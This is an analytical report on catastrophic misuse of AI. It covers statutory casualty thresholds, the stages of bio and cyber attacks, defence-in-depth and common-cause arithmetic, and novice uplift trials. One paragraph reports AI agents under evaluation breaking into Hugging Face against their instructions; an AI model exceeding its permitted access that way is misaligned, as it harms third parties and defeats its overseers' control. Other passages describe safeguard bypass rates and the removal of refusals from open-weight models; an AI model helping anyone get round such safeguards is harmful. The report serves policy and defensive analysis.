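# Why catastrophic misuse of AI cannot be handled by a single tool, and what a governance response would need

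## What catastrophic misuse is and what an attacker has to do

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Most writing on it concerns biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Radiological and nuclear weapons are usually listed too, although they are physically harder to build. Concern about misuse began to affect product releases in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released new models that year with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. In this field, a safeguard is any single measure meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse.

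David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. He also thought that scientists and policymakers were unprepared for that risk. His remarks appear in *Artificial intelligence*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report.

### What counts as misuse

Intent separates misuse from accident. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes weapons risk as intentional and as a risk of competence, meaning that the model does its job well for someone who intends harm. A laboratory worker who follows bad advice from a chatbot and lets a pathogen escape has caused an accident, however many people die. Chin lists different remedies for deliberate and unintended harm. Those for deliberate harm are customer identity checks,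 detection of malicious use and stronger security around the model. Those for unintended harm are better accountability and the study of past failures.

Catastrophic misuse differs from everyday abuse in scale. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, and call such harms well documented, though nobody has systematic figures on how common they are. These crimes call for different tools. Discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of personal data also fall outside catastrophic misuse. The Center for Data Innovation points out that laws on those matters regulate how people use a system, whereas laws on catastrophic risk regulate how developers build one.

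In a newer kind of case, no person intends the attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with their usual refusals on hacking turned down. When an agent acts against its instructions, that is a failure of control, and the remedies lie mostly in how developers train and supervise their systems. The episode is still relevant to misuse because the agents' skills would be just as useful to a person who wanted to break in.

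### Where lawmakers and developers draw the line

A rule about "mass casualties" needs a numerical threshold. California set one in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will contribute materially to such an incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The duties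 that depend on this definition are mostly to publish and report.

Other states have copied the wording. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls that bill's definition virtually identical.

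The threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis. In mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described drafts of the California and New York bills that would have required developers to report incidents causing more than 100 deaths. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, also uses a threshold of 100 people.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards, reserves the term "severe harm" for harm on a far larger scale than the states describe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, stays close to the California figures.

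| Where the line appears | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (separate bill) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
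| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Chin | Several million dead, as an example | No figure; severe disruption of the global order also counts |

The human toll grows by a factor of tens of thousands from the top of the table to the bottom. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk. OpenAI notes that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that its safeguards also cover many harms below the higher threshold. That threshold may change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document that sets it, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

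SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident, so ten attacks that each kill 20 people would not legally count as a catastrophe. Its cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, that excludes a criminal who personally steers a model through an attack and does $2 billion of damage, even though this is clearly catastrophic misuse. The clause on evading control, meanwhile, covers events that are not misuse at all. The legal category therefore only partly overlaps with the ordinary one, and the statutory figures are most useful as a floor. This report covers harm above that floor and treats harm below it as serious crime.

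### The steps of an attack

An attack with a biological or chemical weapon roughly follows a series of steps. Somebody must want to kill a great many people and stay committed through months or years of work. That person needs information, both what textbooks contain and the practical know-how that experienced staff seldom write down. They also need materials and equipment, some of which suppliers sell only to customers they have checked. Then they have to build the weapon and test it, usually failing several times. Releasing it is a separate step that can also fail. After the release, doctors recognise the cause, and health authorities trace contacts and hand out treatment. The final toll depends a good deal on how quickly they do this.

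Chin shortens this to three steps: a model with dangerous capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. The longer list is more useful for thinking about prevention, because each added step is a place where an attack can fail or somebody may notice it.

An AI system can affect most of these steps, though not equally. It can help most directly with information. It can advise on materials but cannot supply them. During building and testing, it would be useful for troubleshooting, which a novice would otherwise need an expert to do. OpenAI's legal framework also describes a further threshold to watch for, at which a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. At that point the model would be building the threat as well as advising on it. AI seems to affect intent least, although a tool that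 makes an attack look feasible may turn a fantasy into a plan. In the last step, the response, AI can also help the defenders.

Nuclear weapons show how difficult the steps after acquiring knowledge can be. OpenAI observes that the knowledge needed to build a working device is extensive and classified, and that someone who had it would still face obstacles with fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. A chatbot that answered every question about physics would not remove those obstacles.

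A cyberattack takes fewer steps. The attacker needs no controlled substances or laboratory, only computers, software and a connection, and can build and test the attack on the same machines, cheaply and as often as they like. (Evaluators benefit from this too. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, while biology would typically require slow and costly laboratory experiments.) Release takes seconds and can reach many victims at once. The attacker still needs intent, information, and a way to find and exploit a weakness, but a single model may now do most of the work of finding and exploiting it. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out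 how to exploit them, without a human directing it from one stage to the next.

Fewer steps mean fewer places to intervene, so more depends on the model's own safeguards and the victims' defences. The difficulty of killing people through a computer network partly compensates for this. The damage has to reach something physical, such as a hospital or a water supply, so a cyberattack will probably cross the billion-dollar threshold more easily than the 50-casualty one.

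### Three kinds of attacker

The Financial Times report names lone attackers, terrorist groups and states as possible users of AI for biological weapons. This division is useful because the three lack different things, so an obstacle that stops one can barely slow another.

A lone attacker has little money, few skills outside one field, and no colleague to point out mistakes. Such a person has the most to gain from an expert AI adviser that never tires or asks awkward questions. Lone attackers are also hard to find in advance because they have no confidant who might report them.

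An organised group can divide the work, raise money and buy equipment through front companies. This also makes it easier to detect, since any recruit could become an informer and every purchase leaves a trace. Such groups already use AI. University of Cambridge research from July 2026, cited by the Financial Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several of the best-known American and Chinese chatbots for purposes including propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering. This is deliberate terrorism, but nothing in the newspaper's account indicates harm on a catastrophic scale.

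A state programme has laboratories, trained staff, secrecy and legal cover. It needs a chatbot's basic knowledge least of all. Where AI might serve it is in speed, or in finding something new, and a company's terms of service will hardly deter it. Governments restrain one another by treaty, intelligence and the threat of retaliation. (SB 53 leaves the lawful activity of the US federal government out of its definition altogether.)

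Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is a well-known example of an organised group. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack meets the casualty threshold for a catastrophe in SB 53, but probably not the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because far fewer than thousands of people died or were gravely injured.

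The attack killed far fewer people than Aum's leaders had hoped, even though the cult had wealth, its own buildings and science graduates among its members. Its attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and spread badly. Chemists had known about sarin since the 1930s, so the cult cannot have failed because the basic science was secret. It had trouble with the later steps of making the agent properly and releasing it.

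People draw opposite lessons from this. Some conclude that if a rich organisation with trained chemists could not manage it, a loner with a chatbot will not either. Others note that some of what Aum lacked was practical know-how, a kind of information that an experienced adviser could have supplied. Several of the specialists who spoke to the Financial Times had the second reading in mind when they brought up the cult. A single case cannot show which reading is right. It does show that information was not the only barrier, but not how many of the other barriers better advice would overcome. Researchers now study that question with controlled trials of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them.

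### Dual use, and who holds the model

Developers cannot leave dangerous knowledge out of their models without also losing useful knowledge, because much of biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve legitimate and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, told the Financial Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. Computer security is also dual use, since a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. Every restriction therefore hinders some honest users. According to the same report, Anthropic's Fable model redirects most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. This presumably applies to a cancer researcher's requests too.

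SB 53 deals with dual use partly by exclusion. It does not count a risk if the information behind it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model to which chatbots belong. This is sensible, because forbidding a chatbot to repeat what is in an encyclopaedia would achieve little. But "substantially similar" is hard to apply when a model gathers scattered public facts, fits them to one user's circumstances and explains why the last attempt failed, because the model does the work of an expert even though, in one sense, it reveals nothing new.

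What a developer can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can see those requests, refuse them, and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Users can run the model on a private machine, where no company sees their requests, and can alter it, including by undoing the training that taught it to refuse, and the developer cannot recall their copies. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is in much the same position, which is why SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure weights they have not released.

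Technical containment means measures in or around one AI system that stop it from giving dangerous help. It includes training a model to refuse, adding a classifier (a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous), watching accounts for suspicious patterns, and managed access, which gives only vetted users the sensitive capabilities. Most public argument about AI misuse is about these measures. They act mainly on one step of an attack, getting information, though they have some effect on building and testing when an attacker comes back for advice. They do nothing about materials an attacker already has or about a person who has downloaded a different model. Software repair, outbreak response and checks on DNA orders act on other steps and against other attackers, but they also have gaps. An assessment of each tool therefore needs to establish which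 steps of an attack it reaches and which of the three attackers it stops at those steps.

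## How separate barriers combine, and why one is not enough

An attack that takes several steps gives defenders several places to put a barrier, and they need more than one because no barrier available today stops everyone. The usual approach is defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still work. The worked examples below use simple arithmetic to show how much protection this can give and what it depends on. Nobody has measured the rates in them for real attackers, so the numbers are illustrative and show only which quantities matter most.

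### Barriers that fail independently

Imagine three barriers in the way of someone who wants to build a weapon: the safeguards on a chatbot, a supplier's checks on its customers, and an intelligence service that looks out for suspicious behaviour. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of attempts that each barrier lets through. Barriers fail independently if getting past one makes an attacker no more likely to get past the others. In that case the chance s that a single attempt succeeds is the product of the shares:

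s = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If each of the three barriers stops 90% of attempts, each p is 0.1 and s is 0.001, or 0.1%, so together they are as effective as a single barrier that stops 99.9%. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases.

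Even when s is small, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. For N independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − s)^N. If s is 0.1%, it is about 2% for 20 attempts and about 63% for 1,000. Which figure is more realistic depends partly on what counts as an attempt, since far more people will ask a chatbot a dangerous question than will ever order materials.

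### Barriers that fail together

The product rule breaks down if one event or weakness can defeat several barriers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 began to lose power from all four of its engines above the Indian Ocean. John Downer opens a paper on redundancy in aviation with this incident. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, and having four engines was little help because the ash reached all of them. (The crew managed to restart engines and landed safely.)

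Suppose that an event of this kind defeats all three barriers with probability c, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of success per attempt becomes

c + (1 − c)s

With c = 5% and s = 0.1%, this is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the earlier figure. A fourth barrier of the same quality would lower it only to 5.0%, while halving c would lower it to 2.6%.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA engineering presentation, Jones (2025) states that redundancy cannot bring the total chance of failure below that of the common cause. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If that were true of barriers that each fail 10% of the time, one barrier would let through 10% of attempts, two 1.8%, three 1.1% and four 1.0%. This fits his observation that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.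 He recommends using different technologies from different manufacturers, with no shared control, power supply or location.

The effect of a common cause also depends on how long it lasts. If it arises independently at each attempt, 14 attempts are enough for a better than even chance of at least one success. A lasting flaw is instead present for everyone or for no one. A 5% chance of such a flaw raises the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts only from 63% to 65%, but if the flaw is present, all 1,000 attempts succeed.

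AI safeguards can also fail together from a common cause. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights escapes the classifiers, the account monitoring and the managed access all at once. Similarity between models is a common cause that is harder to see. If a company builds its classifier from the same kind of model as the chatbot it protects, a request that misleads one may also mislead the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, check and attack, gives some grounds for this worry. It cites an experiment in which coding agents running 23 different models produced 48 versions of one program, and the versions failed together to a substantial degree. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. These findings come from outside misuse prevention, so they apply to misuse safeguards only by analogy.

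Alignment, a neighbouring field, tries to make AI systems themselves behave as intended. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They therefore advise that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. The advice also applies to preventing misuse. For example, a DNA supplier that screens an order does not see the customer's conversation with a chatbot, so wording that got past the chatbot's safeguards does not help the order pass screening.

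### Choosing a route and trying again

An attacker can choose which model to use. Safeguards vary between companies, so if one chatbot refuses, another may not, and an open-weight model may have no working safeguards left. Switching to an unguarded model removes one of the three barriers and raises s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 1%. Over 1,000 attempts, at least one success is then almost certain.

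An attacker's chance of success is the chance on the easiest route they know and can use. If the company with the guarded model improved its safeguards until they stopped 99% of attempts, s would fall to 0.01% on that route but stay at 1% for anyone willing to switch to the other model. The improvement would still stop people who have not heard of the other model or cannot run it, a group that probably includes some lone attackers and hardly any states.

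An attacker can also try again, which makes detection valuable. Let d be the chance that somebody catches the attacker after a failed attempt, and suppose that the attacker carries on until success or capture. Each attempt ends in success with probability s, in capture with probability (1 − s)d, or in a failure that nobody notices, after which the attacker starts over. Only success and capture end the sequence, so the chance that it ends in success is

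s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If s = 1% and there is no detection, an attacker with unlimited time and money is certain to succeed eventually. If d = 10%, the chance of eventual success falls to about 9%. When s is much smaller than d, this chance is close to s divided by d, so doubling the chance of detection (d) helps about as much as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds (s). The table applies the formula to the three values of s in the examples above.

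| Chance of success per attempt (s) | No detection | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (three independent barriers) | 100% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% (one barrier avoided) | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5.1% (common cause added) | 100% | 84% | 35% | 10% |

Persistence already helps attackers against existing models. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, states that sophisticated attackers can still bypass safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A company that closed the account after three failures would cut the overall chance to about 19%, unless the attacker opened another account. In the formula, d is the chance of stopping the person, which closing an account often fails to do. A privately run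 model has no account to close, so detection has to come from some other step, such as a purchase.

### From trenches to Swiss cheese

Defence in depth began as a military idea. Thomas Wellock (2016), historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it to the First World War, when a deep system of connected trenches and strong points replaced the single front line. The metaphor passed to the Manhattan Project, whose staff worried about a catastrophic release of radiation from the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The NRC's *defense in depth* entry lists trained operators, emergency personnel and carefully sealed fuel rods among Hanford's "lines of defense". The idea was official by 1957, when the NRC's predecessor wrote in a report that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached"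 (quoted in NRC, 2016).

The Swiss cheese model came later, from the study of accidents. James Reason, a British psychologist, described the defences of a complex system as a row of barriers with holes in them, like slices of Swiss cheese. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices happen to line up. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, show that the model took ten years to develop and that John Wreathall directly influenced much of it. According to Flight Safety Australia, Rob Lee of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation came up with the name.

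Writers on AI took up both ideas. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrowed defence in depth from reactor safety and computer security, where a failure can be serious enough to justify heavy spending to make it less likely. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) compared the approach to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues drew four slices: training that limits dangerous behaviour, measures in the finished product such as classifiers, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines the approach as layers of independent safeguards and includes controls outside the model, such as those on the reagents a biological attack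 would need.

That definition is harder to meet than the picture suggests, because three of the four slices are technical measures that depend largely on the developer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it may get past most of these measures at once, leaving controls on materials and society's own resilience as the remaining barriers.

Reason's Swiss cheese model is also weaker when the danger is deliberate. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model's holes open and close at random, and that it draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. This suits a hospital, but an attacker looks for holes, remembers where they were and may tell other people. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes a similar point about nuclear sites, where intelligent opponents may think of a strategy the designers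 never considered.

Even specialists interpret the Swiss cheese model differently. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them in health-care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. Of these, 89% agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% agreed that adding a slice does. Only 16% recognised that a procedure to limit the consequences of an error is also a slice. The sample was self-selected, so the percentages are rough. The last figure still matters here because outbreak response is this kind of slice and is easy to forget in an argument about chatbots.

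### One strong chokepoint against many weak layers

Sometimes the money and attention devoted to several weak barriers would do more good in a single strong one. Three independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts let through 12.5%, while one that stops 90% lets through 10%. If the three better barriers from the earlier example share a 5% common-cause failure, a single barrier that stops 99% is much more effective. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, criticise managers who assume that a redundant component halves the chance of failure. That would require the components to fail independently, which is rare because they may be under the same external loads. They add that redundancy generally reduces failures, but at a cost.

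Relying on a chokepoint makes sense only if every route to the harm passes through it, attackers have no substitute, and everyone who controls it applies the check. Fissile material comes closest to meeting these conditions, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it and very few places produce it. DNA synthesis is a candidate in biology. No single company's chatbot qualifies while other chatbots have similar abilities, and a cyberattack needs no scarce material.

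Defenders also have to know that the chokepoint works, which can take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a barrier lets through less than 0.1% of attempts, testers need about 3,000 realistic attempts without a single success. To be equally confident that a barrier stops at least 90%, they need only about 30 such attempts. Testing three of these weaker barriers separately therefore takes about 90 attempts, but the results don't show whether the three fail together. To establish that, testers have to attack the whole sequence or have good reasons to think that the barriers share no weakness.

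Defenders rarely have to choose between the two approaches. A good chokepoint is a barrier with a very small p on every route. Where one exists, it makes sense to strengthen it first and keep the other barriers in case it fails.

### When extra barriers make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection like this could increase the danger, partly because an added component may bring a fault that disables all the others.

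Sagan used the example of jet engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine may keep a plane in the air if the others fail, but it may also explode or start a fire that destroys them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose that each engine also had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance of a crash would then be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15% with four, so two engines would be safest. Sagan notes that Boeing chose two for its 777 after an analysis of this type.

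The earlier formula with c cannot produce this result because it assumes the common cause is equally likely however many barriers there are. Under that assumption, another barrier may be useless but never harmful. In Sagan's example, each new component adds its own chance of defeating the rest. At a nuclear site, the equivalent is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Managed access to an AI model can carry a similar danger if it switches off the classifiers for vetted users, because anyone who cheats the vetting also gets past the classifiers.

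Sagan's other concerns were about how people respond to extra protection. Guards who know that colleagues are on duty may slacken, which he calls social shirking, and organisations that feel well protected may take bigger risks. He attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly to such risk-taking. Managers approved a launch in extreme cold after an official reminded them that a second O-ring, a type of seal, would hold if the first one leaked, but the cold had made both less resilient. An AI developer could similarly release a riskier model because DNA suppliers screen their orders, while the suppliers count on the developer to refuse dangerous requests.

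Bunn, who studied nuclear security at Harvard, called Sagan's argument a warning, not proof that extra guards do harm. The result of Sagan's model of shirking depends on how quickly guards slacken as more are added. In the model, a lone guard is 75% effective and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six achieves nothing. When Bunn instead cut effectiveness by 15% of its current value for each added guard, the collapse disappeared. With a cut of 5%, the force soon became almost perfectly effective. No public data showed which version was right. Bunn added that a larger force can put two people on every critical task, which limits what one traitor can do.

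Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's mechanisms in a simplified security system. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the effect of infiltration. Overconfidence left the system more exposed to infiltrators, but did not by itself make security fall as guards were added. The simulation rests on assumptions rather than records of real guards. One important assumption is that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number rose.

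Sagan's objection is therefore most serious when defenders add safeguards faster than they can supervise them, when a new safeguard has power over the old ones, or when a company treats the new one as permission to take a bigger risk. The objection is weaker when separate organisations run the safeguards, cannot switch off one another's systems, and answer for their own failures. A hospital laboratory that monitors for unusual infections cannot disable a chatbot's classifier, but a developer could still become careless because the laboratory exists.

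Bunn's way to settle such questions was to run tests. Nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", which is the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and mock attackers then try to break in. The values of p in the formulas also need a defined attacker, because they will differ between lone attackers, groups and states.

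## How much AI helps an attacker

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on the quality of the advice they can get. Researchers usually measure uplift, the part that AI adds, by setting two groups the same task, one with AI and the internet and the other with the internet alone, and then comparing the shares who succeed:

uplift = (share who succeed with AI) / (share who succeed without it)

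A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. The baseline matters as much as the model. A chatbot adds less for someone who already has a good textbook, and a fivefold uplift raises a one-in-a-million chance to only five in a million.

No study can measure how much AI helps with a whole attack. Nobody may lawfully build and release a weapon to see whether it works, so researchers test harmless stand-ins for some of the steps. They give paid volunteers materials that a real attacker would have to buy without arousing suspicion, and the volunteers lack an attacker's motive and fear of arrest. Success would also be too rare for a trial of practical size to detect a difference. If one novice in 1,000 could complete an attack without AI and two in 1,000 could with it, a trial would need more than 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

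Early studies tested only planning. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models they used were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could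 use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the results cannot be explained by classifiers blocking answers.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A harmless virus stood in for a dangerous one. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could try as often as they liked, but they had no instructions and had to work out which items on an inventory they needed. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

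Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence against a smaller effect.

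The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would manage a task unaided, about 14% would manage it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

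Both groups of participants rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, belief in the models' usefulness fell among participants who had access to them and rose among those who did not. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, recalls in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

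### Wrong advice and wrong materials

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later found a good deal of such advice in the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 article by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looks closely at the DNA task. The task begins with choosing materials and a method, which requires only a computer. The original records suggested that nearly everyone had chosen the right materials. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any, 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. Inexperience with lab work seemed to be the main obstacle.

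But many people had requested several candidates at once and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the last attempt in each person's notebook and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and four more the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) based on the original records. The higher figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because the people who sorted good advice from bad may have been more careful than the rest, and therefore better at the bench.

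Developers can correct a chatbot's mistakes, although it cannot give a novice manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore think a new trial could show more uplift.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so it remains unknown whether correct advice would have enabled the other participants to finish the product or only to reach the next obstacle. It is also unknown how much people have learned about using these tools since 2025. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose staff include one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and the work at more than a year for a team of four. That is a modest sum for this industry, but developers release several new models in the time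 a trial takes.

### Novices and experts at a computer

On computer-based tasks the effect of AI is much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, none of which involved a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer tasks under one condition only. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.)

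| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer: all problem sets, adjusted (Zhang and colleagues) | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
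| Computer: long virology problem, key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 58.2% |

AI made no clear difference to how participants did on the long virology problem, where the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help most with finding the right literature, which participants did not need to do here. Refusals by the models and an omission in the instructions make that result harder to interpret. Refusals were otherwise a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.

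Developers rely on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to cover the practical skill of working out why an experiment failed, something textbooks tend to leave out. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its questions are hard even for specialists. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times, while the newest models at the time scored between 55% and 61% on their own. SecureBio also reports that an unreleased 2026 model outscored every expert in its comparison group. Novices with AI scored 28%, above the expert average, although on most of the tests the best model did better without a novice.

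*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test items no longer distinguish one model from another. High scores on easy questions would reveal little about risk, but the recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

### Why tests and laboratory work disagree

The expert who writes a test question has already chosen the technical terms and supplied the relevant facts, whereas a novice at the bench must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer. In the computer study, people with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses one mark on a test, but in a laboratory it can waste a week, and the later steps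 fail too.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a parallel in medicine, a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, tried to identify the condition and decided what to do. Those with chatbots did no better than those who used web searches or their own judgement, even though the models excel at medical examinations. Participants often did not know which details to give the model. The tasks required no handling of equipment, so poor communication alone can cancel out a model's advantage.

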